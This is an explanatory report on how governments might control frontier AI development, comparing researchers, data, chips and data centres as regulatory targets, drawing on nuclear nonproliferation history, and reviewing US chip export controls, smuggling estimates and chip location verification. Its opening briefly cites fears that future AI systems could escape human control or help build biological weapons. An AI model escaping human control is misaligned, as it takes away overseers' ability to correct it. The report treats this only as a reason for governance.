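# Controlling dangerous AI development: should rules target researchers, chips or infrastructure?

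## What a government can act on when it wants to control AI development

Building an artificial intelligence (AI) system such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude involves several kinds of work. Researchers devise methods, companies gather data, factories make specialised chips, and data centres run those chips for weeks or months to produce a single system. Governments have begun to regulate parts of this process. Some officials fear that future systems could help someone build a biological weapon or could escape human control, and some mainly want to keep a rival state from catching up. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, the European Union places duties on companies that train the largest systems, and a few proposals would forbid certain research altogether.

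A rule to control AI development needs a regulatory target, meaning the person, organisation, object or facility it acts on. The choice matters because the possible targets differ greatly. For example, customs officers can hold a shipment of chips at a port, but they can't stop ideas from spreading that way.

### From an idea to a finished model

A large language model is a program that learns from a vast body of text to write, answer questions and produce computer code. Researchers design its structure and the procedure by which it learns, which people in the field call algorithms. A good algorithm can improve a model greatly without more data or computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) notes that the inventors of the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, worked with roughly the same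 amounts of both as their predecessors. The number of people who can advance the state of the art is fairly small, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates an international halt to frontier AI development. A government could monitor these people's work, restrict their travel or forbid some of their research.

The model also needs data, including web pages, books, code, and examples that paid workers write or grade. Much of this is publicly available online, and specialist firms such as Scale AI and Mercor sell more.

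Training a model on the data requires AI chips, which are processors designed for the parallel arithmetic that AI uses. Nvidia's H100 is the best known. Nvidia designs its chips, but other companies manufacture them, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC depends on machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. A government can therefore target the chips, the factories that make them, or the machines those factories use.

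Data centres hold thousands of these chips and need heavy cooling equipment and as much electricity as a town. The company that trains the model often owns neither the building nor the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI hardware and models. A government can therefore target the owners of the hardware separately from the companies that train models on it. It can also act on electricity. A new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection, according to the economist Akimitsu's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so officials who grant permits and connections already affect who can build.

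The central actor is the frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. It decides what to train, tests the result and chooses how to release it. It is the most conventional target because it has officers, an address and a bank account. It produces a file of numbers, called the model's weights. Some developers keep the weights private and let customers use the model over the internet, while others publish the weights for anyone to download. Barnett puts the weights of the leading published models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

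Economists say a supplier is upstream of its customers, who are downstream of it. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used these terms to describe relationships among about 9,700 organisations, which they found in more than 13,000 public documents. These relationships look more like a web than a chain, since one company may sell chips to a developer, invest in it and compete with it. But some stages, called chokepoints, have so few suppliers that whoever controls them controls everything downstream. The map covers only organisations, so it leaves out individual researchers, although laws can apply to them too.

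### Training, inference and the units of computing power

AI systems use computing power, usually called compute, in two ways. Training creates a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights until it predicts its training material well. Inference is running an existing model, for instance to answer a user's question. Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train, but that a single copy then runs on a few. Serving hundreds of millions of users takes many copies, however, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for inference and the rest for research and training. Because the same chips can do both jobs, a rule that takes chips away from training may also take them away from ordinary users.

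The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it performs, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Some laws set a training compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which they apply to a training run or model. Analysts measure stocks of chips in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the maximum speed of each chip type by that of an H100. Google's TPUv7 chip is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Actual performance can differ from these theoretical speeds.

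A small calculation connects the units. Epoch AI puts the training of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose that an H100 sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second, about half its maximum on paper. In a day it performs 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, so:

- 100,000 H100s would finish the run in about 58 days;
- 1,000 H100s would need almost sixteen years.

If researchers find a method that reaches the same capability with a tenth of the operations, 10,000 chips can do the job in 58 days. After a second improvement of that size, 1,000 chips can. Such gains are called algorithmic progress. Estimates of its speed vary widely, but it weakens any rule with a fixed threshold. According to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), nations may no longer be able to monitor all the compute that matters if dangerous capabilities need less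 of it.

### The case for acting on compute

Most product regulation deals with sale and use, but Sastry and colleagues argue that rules on use alone would miss the worst cases. A copy of a model runs on so little hardware that regulators would struggle to find every copy, and thieves or hostile states could ignore the law and run stolen weights. Some harms also spread far beyond the place of use. If a model designs a pathogen for one person, for example, the damage is done once the design circulates. Sastry and colleagues therefore want rules on development as well, and they think compute is the best of the inputs to development to watch.

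Part of their argument is that compute is important to AI progress. Over thirteen years, the compute used in notable training runs grew by a factor of 350 million, and performance on the training task improved predictably as it grew. The larger part is about feasibility. They argue that compute has four properties that make it governable.

Large AI computing clusters are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Epoch AI, a nonprofit with no legal powers, has measured 99 AI data centres from satellite images and building permits. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, holds the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s. In September 2026, when the inventory had 86 sites, it covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Satellite images don't show which computations run inside a building, however. Ideas are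 harder still to observe, because researchers can develop them without large facilities.

Compute is also excludable, meaning its holder can keep others from using it. Whoever has the chips can unplug them or refuse to rent them, and while one customer uses a chip, nobody else can. Owners of data and algorithms can keep them secret for a time, but after publication anyone can copy them with almost no effort or expense, and the owner loses nothing by it. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

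Compute is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips, and each type of chip has a known speed, memory and communication bandwidth. Talent has no comparable unit, since citation counts favour older researchers and vary by field. However, Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that governments with compute thresholds have relied on figures that developers report, and none has built an independent way to check them.

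The last property is a concentrated supply chain. Akimitsu measured this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which squares each supplier's percentage share of a market and adds the results. Four equal firms score 2,500 and a monopoly scores 10,000. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Use of frontier models scored about 1,150 (on data from a single platform) and cloud computing scored 1,410. The high-speed memory in AI chips scored 4,174, the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor scored 8,100, and EUV machines scored 10,000. Chip-making generally has fewer suppliers further upstream.

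Concentrated supply gives a government power when buyers have no substitute. Gallium, a metal used in chips, makes up so little of a chip's cost that a higher price would hardly matter, but a manufacturer that cannot get any cannot make the chip. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium. It began requiring export licences in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024. More than one government can therefore use a chokepoint in the chip supply chain.

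Sastry and colleagues rated the inputs to training, and the trained model itself, on all four properties:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

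The table's ratings are judgements, and several of the 2024 paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in how governments regulate AI. Four of the nineteen, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, call suspicion on this score healthy in their summary, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) arrive at a similar ranking by asking how specialised each resource is and how much physical space it takes up. This is weak confirmation, because two of them, Lennart Heim and Miles Brundage, also worked on the 2024 paper. Talent does better in the table than one might expect, with a "medium" on every property except quantifiability. According to the 2024 paper, the main obstacle to controlling researchers is civil liberties, specifically privacy and freedom of association and thought.

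Advocates of compute controls concede that they have weaknesses. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, and a threshold low enough to cover a dangerous model of that size would also cover many harmless ones. Algorithmic progress also makes any fixed threshold less effective over time, because developers can reach the same ability with less compute. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield reply in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024) that the most capable models will still come from the few actors with the most compute, as long as additional compute keeps improving models. That reply works if the danger lies in whichever model is most advanced, but it helps much less if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, such as the ability to guide an amateur through making a pathogen, because actors with modest hardware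 will eventually reach that level too.

### Questions for comparing targets

The four properties of compute are reasons to target it, but a somewhat wider set of questions is useful for comparing chips with factories, companies or people as targets.

1. Can the government find the target? A large data centre is easy to find, a smuggled chip less so, and an unpublished idea may be invisible.
2. Can the government withhold it? Finding a published algorithm is trivial and does nothing to stop its use.
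3. Is there a substitute? A developer who cannot buy chips may rent them abroad, use more of a weaker kind, or find a method that needs fewer.
4. Who else bears the burden? The leading developers do not use most of the world's AI compute, as the title of Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* states outright. A rule on every AI chip would land on many businesses and scientists who train nothing dangerous.
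5. What rights does the rule touch? Limits on research bear on speech and on the freedom to work and travel. Monitoring of data centres can expose customers' private data and commercial secrets.
6. How long will the control last? Barnett sorts possible failures by whether a government could undo them. He considers tampering with chip monitors reversible and the spread of untracked chips difficult to reverse. Algorithmic progress and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model he calls almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can unlearn a method or prove that every copy of a file is gone.

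The answers can conflict. Researchers, for example, are few and most have known employers, so they are a reasonably good target on the first question and a bad one on the fifth.

Whether a control has worked depends on what the government wanted from it. Heim and colleagues report that governments already use compute for purposes that include limiting misuse, supporting domestic industry and competing with other states. A ban on chip exports meant to keep a country ahead of a rival succeeds if the rival's developers fall behind. That result may do little to prevent a catastrophe, since developers at home can go on building the systems that people fear, perhaps faster because they have more chips to themselves. Limits on where AI engineers may travel can likewise protect a company's trade secrets without making its research any safer. A tool built for one purpose can also serve another. Barnett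 considers the infrastructure for slowing or steering AI development largely the same as the infrastructure for halting it. A register of chips that one government sets up to catch smugglers could later help another government enforce a treaty.

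## The nuclear precedent: controlling material, secrets and scientists

Since 1945 governments have tried to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, mainly by controlling fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium whose atoms split in a bomb. Many advocates of compute controls take this as their model. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues want states to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", a counterpart to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that would restrict non-members' access to the best chips. But governments also guarded nuclear secrets and monitored nuclear scientists, so the same history is evidence about controlling knowledge and people.

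### The argument from material

A blunt version of the case appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Bring "Ban faster SIMD semiconductors" into the Overton window* (17 February 2023). SIMD chips apply one instruction to many numbers at once, which suits them to AI, and the Overton window is the range of policies that politicians will discuss. The author argues that a smart high-school student could design a simple gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another, but that enriching the uranium is much harder. Enrichment takes a huge plant full of tubes that spin faster than sound, and the plant needs motor controllers, strong alloys and precisely made parts from many industries. A government that blocks any one of these supplies can halt the project.

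The post applies the same reasoning to AI. The design of GPT, the family of models behind ChatGPT, "fits on a napkin", while the chips used to train such models come from the most complicated manufacturing process in history. The post therefore argues that governments should restrict the chips.

As evidence, the author puts research at less than 10% of the budget of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Spending records support this. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists $1.89 billion of spending through 1945, including $74 million for Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, and a separate $70 million for research and development. Together these two items make up 7.6% of the total, or 9.0% with Clinton Laboratories, a smaller site at Oak Ridge. In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein (2013) estimates that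 about 80% of the money went to plants that produced fissile material. He thinks Germany failed to build a bomb mainly because it never turned its laboratory understanding into an industrial programme.

Research can be essential even when it takes a small share of the budget. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that scientists were necessary to build the bomb but could not have built it alone.

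The post also argues that even high compliance might not be enough. Even if 99% of physicists refused to work on a bomb, the remaining 1% would be more than enough to make one. Likewise, if 99% of AI researchers obeyed a rule to do only safe work, the other 1% "might still kill everyone".

The strength of this argument depends on who the 1% are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies and about 70,000 people attend the top conferences. One per cent is 50 people in the first group and 700 in the second. The paper also cites David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. Fifty defectors would be a serious team if they came from that small group,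 but probably not if they were average conference attendees.

The defectors would also need chips. On the post's premises, an AI researcher without them is about as dangerous as a physicist without uranium. So the 1% argument is a good reason not to rely on a research ban alone, but it doesn't show that a ban is useless. The same argument applies to hardware. One per cent of the chips in Colossus 2, the Memphis data centre, is about 14,750 H100-equivalents. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, those chips could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about thirteen months. But smugglers would have to gather them in one place and wire them together, which is harder to hide than a meeting of 50 people.

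### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Physicists were the first to try to control nuclear knowledge. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, realised in 1933 that a chain reaction might release the energy in atomic nuclei. One neutron would split a nucleus, which would release more neutrons to split others. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) describes how Szilard tried to keep the results of such research from Nazi Germany.

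In early 1939, after German scientists had split uranium, physicists did not yet know how many neutrons each split released. Szilard asked his colleague Enrico Fermi at Columbia University to keep such work secret, and Fermi replied, "Nuts!" By the end of March, however, Szilard and his friends had persuaded the Columbia group to delay its papers. They had also won support from leading British physicists and a promise of cooperation from a laboratory in Washington. Authors would still send papers to journals to establish who came first, but the journals would hold them back, and the results would circulate privately among laboratories outside the dictatorships.

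Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris declined. They had seen a news report wrongly crediting Americans with their discovery, feared losing funds to rivals who published, and doubted that everyone would keep to a pact promoted by a few refugees. In April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split. Within weeks, physicists in Germany and Britain had alerted their governments, and official research programmes followed. One laboratory was enough to defeat the plan, much as in the 1% argument.

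A second attempt worked better. In June 1940, as the German army overran France, the physicist Gregory Breit asked American journal editors to send him any paper on fission before printing it. His committee cleared harmless papers for publication and showed sensitive ones only to a limited number of researchers. Scientists whose papers were withheld could expect publication later, with the original date attached. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without any government involvement and more than a year before the United States entered the war.

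The danger was obvious by then, but Breit also had a chokepoint, because nearly every important American physics paper passed through one editor, John Tate of the *Physical Review*. AI researchers can put their papers online without a journal's approval.

### Did secrecy mislead the Germans?

The best-known claim for Szilard's success concerns graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few. Szilard wanted to keep the figure secret, Fermi lost his temper, and a senior colleague asked Fermi to comply. In January 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured much higher absorption, and German scientists came to rely on heavy water, which they never obtained enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might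 conceivably have changed the course of the war. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), which considers how the United States could lawfully classify AI research, quotes an Oak Ridge history that makes a similar point in a note.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, re-examined the German reports and reached a different conclusion. Bothe's figure was too high partly because his graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons so strongly that a few parts per million ruin a moderator. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, detected the boron within months. In its review of February 1942, the army acknowledged the impurity but rejected graphite anyway, because German industry could not make a purer kind. The best raw material was petroleum coke, a residue of oil refining. Germany had lost its American supply in January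 1940, and its steelmakers were short of all kinds of coke. The Americans solved their boron problem by finding an unusually clean coke in Pennsylvania and using a wartime order to take over a manufacturer's production.

If Park and colleagues are right, Szilard withheld a number that the Germans could have done little with. This is uncertain, because Fermi's figure would have reached them almost two years before the army's decision and might have prompted an earlier search for clean coke. But the evidence now suggests that the Germans lacked material more than knowledge, which supports the LessWrong argument more than it supports Szilard's reputation. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports a similar judgement by the researcher Katja Grace, who credits Szilard with limited or ambiguous success at best.

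Other withheld papers may have mattered more. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a manuscript predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, later called plutonium. Turner hadn't realised that this was the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication.

### Information that is secret from birth

After the war the US government made nuclear secrecy permanent. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called restricted data, which covers "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", as well as the production of fissile material and its use for power. Restricted data is "born secret", meaning that the law protects it from the moment somebody creates it, unless the government decides that publication is safe, whereas ordinary government information becomes secret when an official classifies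 it. A private scientist can therefore produce a state secret by accident, and unauthorised disclosure can bring a fine or prison. Courts have never settled whether these restrictions are constitutional.

Mark and Scher consider the Act a ready model for classifying AI research. They point out that only nine states have nuclear weapons and that no terrorist group is known to have one, but they call the system's success "indirect". Their caution is justified, because controls on uranium and plutonium over the same period could explain the result by themselves. Secrecy had also failed against the most determined rival, since Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose study Hatz reviews, concludes that an AI project as secure as Los Alamos would still leak its key ideas, so rival teams would stay close behind.

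Some secrets are easier to keep than others. According to Wellerstein, the US government's official account of the bomb in 1945 was full of physics because physicists around the world already knew most of it. The government left out the chemistry, the metallurgy and the engineering of the large plants. This know-how was hard to rediscover and useful only to someone trying to build the same kind of plant. The nearest AI equivalent is probably the craft of making advanced chips, or the practical details of a large training run. A new algorithm that fits in a few lines is more like the physics.

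### Capturing scientists and paying them

In the last months of the Second World War, the United States and Britain sent a mission called Alsos into Europe to seize German nuclear scientists, find out how far they had got, and keep them and their work from the Soviet Union. It did well as an intelligence operation, and the 394 German reports it saved are the archive Park and colleagues worked from. At best it delayed the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949. A parallel American programme, Project Overcast, hired German rocket engineers. Scher and colleagues describe it as a way of controlling researchers "by simply paying them well".

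Pay was also the main tool after the Soviet Union collapsed. Thousands of weapons scientists faced poverty, and Western governments feared that some would sell their skills abroad. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, aimed to keep them working on peaceful projects and in touch with foreign colleagues. Scher and colleagues cite the centre as a precedent for monitoring where former AI researchers work and supporting those who lose their jobs under a ban. They state its purpose but not its results, which would be hard to measure because nobody can count the scientists who would have left without the money. An AI version would cost far more per person because it would have to compete with some of the world's richest companies, although a ban would reduce the number of such offers. Szilard had seen the same problem in 1940, when he proposed extra pay for young physicists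 who gave up publication.

### Where chips differ from uranium

Sastry and colleagues note that chips are not radioactive, so border guards cannot find them with a radiation detector. Chips also have far more legitimate customers. The International Atomic Energy Agency watches facilities that handle nuclear material, which hardly anyone else has a use for. Companies sell parallel processors by the million for video games as well as for AI, and the two kinds differ only in degree. A rule can still cover only the most powerful data-centre chips. The blogger Scott Alexander defends such regulation in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), but he accepts that governments might have to modify phone and laptop chips if those devices became able to train dangerous models.

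The finished products differ even more, because a state needs more uranium for each new bomb, while a developer can copy a trained model's weights. Anyone who obtains a copy avoids the stage where chip controls are strongest. Both Ansari and Sastry et al. count this as a major limit of the comparison.

The amount of "material" AI needs also falls. Bomb designers learned to use less uranium too, and Wellerstein mentions that Oppenheimer suggested reworking the contents of the Hiroshima bomb into several more efficient bombs. But physics sets a minimum for any given bomb design, and no one has found a comparable minimum for AI. Scher and colleagues observe that people learn from far less data than current models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist.

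Countries struggled to agree on controls even for uranium. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have owned the world's dangerous nuclear facilities. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it thought the plan would preserve American dominance. According to one study in Hatz's review, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep newcomers out. No event has yet united governments' views of AI as much as Hiroshima united their views of the bomb.

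### What a leaky control can buy

Defenders of chip controls can accept all of this and still argue that a control may be worth having even if it eventually fails. Nuclear controls did not stop every state that wanted a bomb, but they made the attempt slow, expensive and conspicuous. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an older essay, claims only that regulating chip factories could delay a feared technology, the emulation of human brains on computers.

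A simple model gives an idea of the delay. Suppose a control limits a country to a hundredth of the chips it needs to reach some dangerous ability, and its stock never grows. If better methods halve the requirement every year, the country gets there in between six and seven years. If they cut it to a third every year, the country takes a little over four years, and if they cut it to a tenth, two. Smuggling or home-made chips would shorten these times. A ban on publishing better methods would lengthen them if it held, so even controls on knowledge that are too weak to work alone can support controls on material.

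People disagree about whether a delay of a few years is worthwhile. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* argues that such policy comes too late if dangerous AI is near, and that the benefits a country gets from AI will matter more if it is far off. After readers objected, the author added that export controls, unlike production policy, probably would matter. The value of a delay also depends on how it is used. Ord's conclusion about leaks suggests that anyone who leaves safety research until the last moment, relying on secrecy to hold rivals back, may have only a very short lead in which to do it.

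## US export controls on AI chips and the tracking of chips after sale

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China. Smugglers have evaded the rules on a large scale, probably moving hundreds of thousands of chips. The rules are still the best available evidence of what a control on hardware can achieve when it is widely evaded.

### Which chips need a licence

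The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the licences. An exporter tells BIS what it wants to ship, to whom and for what purpose, and BIS approves the sale, refuses it or attaches conditions. BIS also announces in advance how it will treat each type of application. It refuses almost every application that falls under a "presumption of denial" and weighs applications individually under "case-by-case review".

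BIS lists controlled goods by number. The number 3A090 covers advanced chips, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. The main test for a chip is its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bits in each number)

The formula includes a 2 because each step consists of two operations, a multiplication and an addition. It also multiplies by the length of the numbers in bits, to cancel out the speed chips gain from working on shorter, less precise numbers. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion steps a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 990 × 8, or about 15,800. On 16-bit numbers it performs half as many steps a second, so its TPP is the same.

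A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip with a TPP of about 2,400, for the Chinese market. Since 2023 BIS has also applied a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area. The test covers some dense chips with a TPP below 4,800, because a buyer could combine many of them.

Licence requirements depend on the buyer's ownership as well as the destination. BIS's Country Group D:5 lists countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. A company headquartered in one of these countries needs a licence to receive the chips anywhere in the world, and so do its foreign subsidiaries.

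### How US law applies to chips made in Taiwan

Many of the chips that TSMC makes for Nvidia never enter the United States, but American law still applies to them through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, US export controls can cover a foreign-made chip as if it came from the United States if the factory used certain American technology, software or equipment to make it. Practically every advanced chip factory uses American equipment, so the rule covers most of the world's AI chips. The version for advanced computing chips applies to shipments to every country, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

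BIS takes its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the government restrict goods that could strengthen another country's military or harm American security and foreign policy. Conspiring to violate the Act carries up to 20 years in prison. Congress exempted the Act from most of the law under which American judges review regulations, so companies can rarely challenge a rule in court, and BIS does not have to ask for public comments before issuing one.

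In August 2025 Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China, and that December President Trump announced that the government would take 25% of sales of the more powerful H200. Critics objected that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that the Act forbids fees for licence applications. The government then set up the H200 payment as a tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way to China.

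Companies also complain that they can't tell what the law is, and the history of the rules gives them some reason.

### Changes of direction, 2022–2026

The first rule, in October 2022, restricted chips based on both their speed and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. BIS dropped the connection test a year later, which brought the H800 under the controls, and Nvidia introduced the H20. Chinese buyers imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). In April 2025 BIS required a licence for the H20 too. It reversed this decision in July, but by then the Chinese government wanted to discourage purchases for its own reasons, and it restricted imports of the chip.

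In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the rule's three tiers of countries to classes of travel. Close allies had almost unrestricted access to chips. Most countries could buy limited quantities and earn somewhat better terms, while China and other adversaries were barred. The rule also covered the weights of some models. Industry and several allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

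It then loosened the controls on China itself. In January 2026 BIS moved licence applications for the H200 and chips of similar power from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The ceiling for this review is a TPP of 21,000, more than four times the threshold at which a chip needs a licence. The H200 is below the ceiling, and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are far above it.

The Diffusion Rule had moved some existing licence requirements from one part of the regulations to another, so when the government stopped enforcing the rule, exporters began to ask whether those requirements still applied. Meanwhile, Chinese companies bought chips through subsidiaries in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. On 29 May 2026 an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington. Two days later, BIS published guidance stating that any company with a Chinese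 ultimate parent needed a licence, wherever the company was located, and that this had been the law since November 2023.

Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that some officials privately disagreed with BIS's reading and thought their administration had opened the gap by mistake. If BIS is right, sellers may have broken the law in deals they thought were legal. A new rule in November 2026 formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule and added controls on remote access.

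### How many chips reached China illegally

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The number almost certainly comes from Epoch AI, whose median estimate is 466,000 chips. Many of these are newer than the H100, so they amount to about 660,000 H100-equivalents.

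Epoch AI estimated this number in two ways. On the export side, it added up all the chips publicly alleged to be diverted or missing in indictments and news investigations, which came to about 157,000. It then lowered the total to account for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators find about a quarter of diverted chips, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. The median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

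Epoch AI also made an estimate from the Chinese side. It multiplied the number of dealers in smuggled chips by the amount each might sell in a year, then added a share for buyers who avoid dealers, which gave an estimate of 700,000. The combined estimate has a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

An earlier estimate, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, relied partly on online advertisements. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of roughly 100,000 H100s, though it considered these data patchy and probably unreliable. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology, extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. Epoch AI compares the three, with 90% ranges in brackets:

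| | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.01 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.09 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it appears, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's assumptions about dealers. Two cases also make up almost nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations, so the export-side estimate would fall considerably if either turned out to be much smaller than alleged. Still, a true number under 100,000 would be surprising, given how many separate schemes have come to light.

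The larger of the two cases involves the server maker Supermicro. In March 2026 the Department of Justice announced charges against a co-founder of the company and two other men, in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert*. Prosecutors allege that a firm in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers under the scheme, and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that denies wrongdoing. AP's *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the Justice Department unsealed an indictment of a Chinese electronics executive who allegedly diverted servers on Megaspeed's behalf. No court has yet ruled on either set of allegations.

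### The effect on Chinese developers

Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips would be about a third of China's AI computing power, which implies that China had around two million H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2025. The Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis alone now has almost 1.5 million. So Chinese developers are short of chips, even with the smuggled ones.

Chinese production has not filled the gap. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024. Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China that year, most of them models it had weakened to satisfy the export rules. Even Huawei's output relied on a stockpile of parts made abroad by TSMC, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* by SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry. SemiAnalysis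 expected the stockpile to run out but thought the Chinese manufacturer SMIC would have enough capacity to replace it.

The effect on models is much harder to see. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were only some months behind the best American ones, but nobody knows how good they would have been if their developers had been able to buy chips freely. A shortage may also hurt more in other ways, because a company that puts most of its chips into one impressive model may have too few left to run it for many customers or to try out new ideas.

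Tang and Tran (2026) write in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that the decision to sell H200s helps Chinese companies make up for their shortage of chips in the short term when they train frontier models. If that's right, the earlier refusal to sell such chips slowed them down, although it's unknown by how many months.

### Checking where a chip is

Once a chip has left the country, BIS has trouble finding out where it goes. Officials can study trade records, follow tips and visit buyers, but the chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before anyone installs it. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, as saying that "right now, there's no reliable way" for BIS to know where exported chips end up. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export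 Control* (2025) discusses a Reuters report that authorities have hidden trackers in some shipments.

Location verification would let the chip itself help. The best-known version uses the delay of a signal:

1. A trusted server, at a known place, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that the right chip answered, and measures how long the reply took.
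4. Since no signal can travel faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the server and the chip.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore contacts a chip and gets a reply after 6 milliseconds. The signal had at most 3 milliseconds for each direction, so the chip is within 600 kilometres. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, around 300 kilometres away, but not in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

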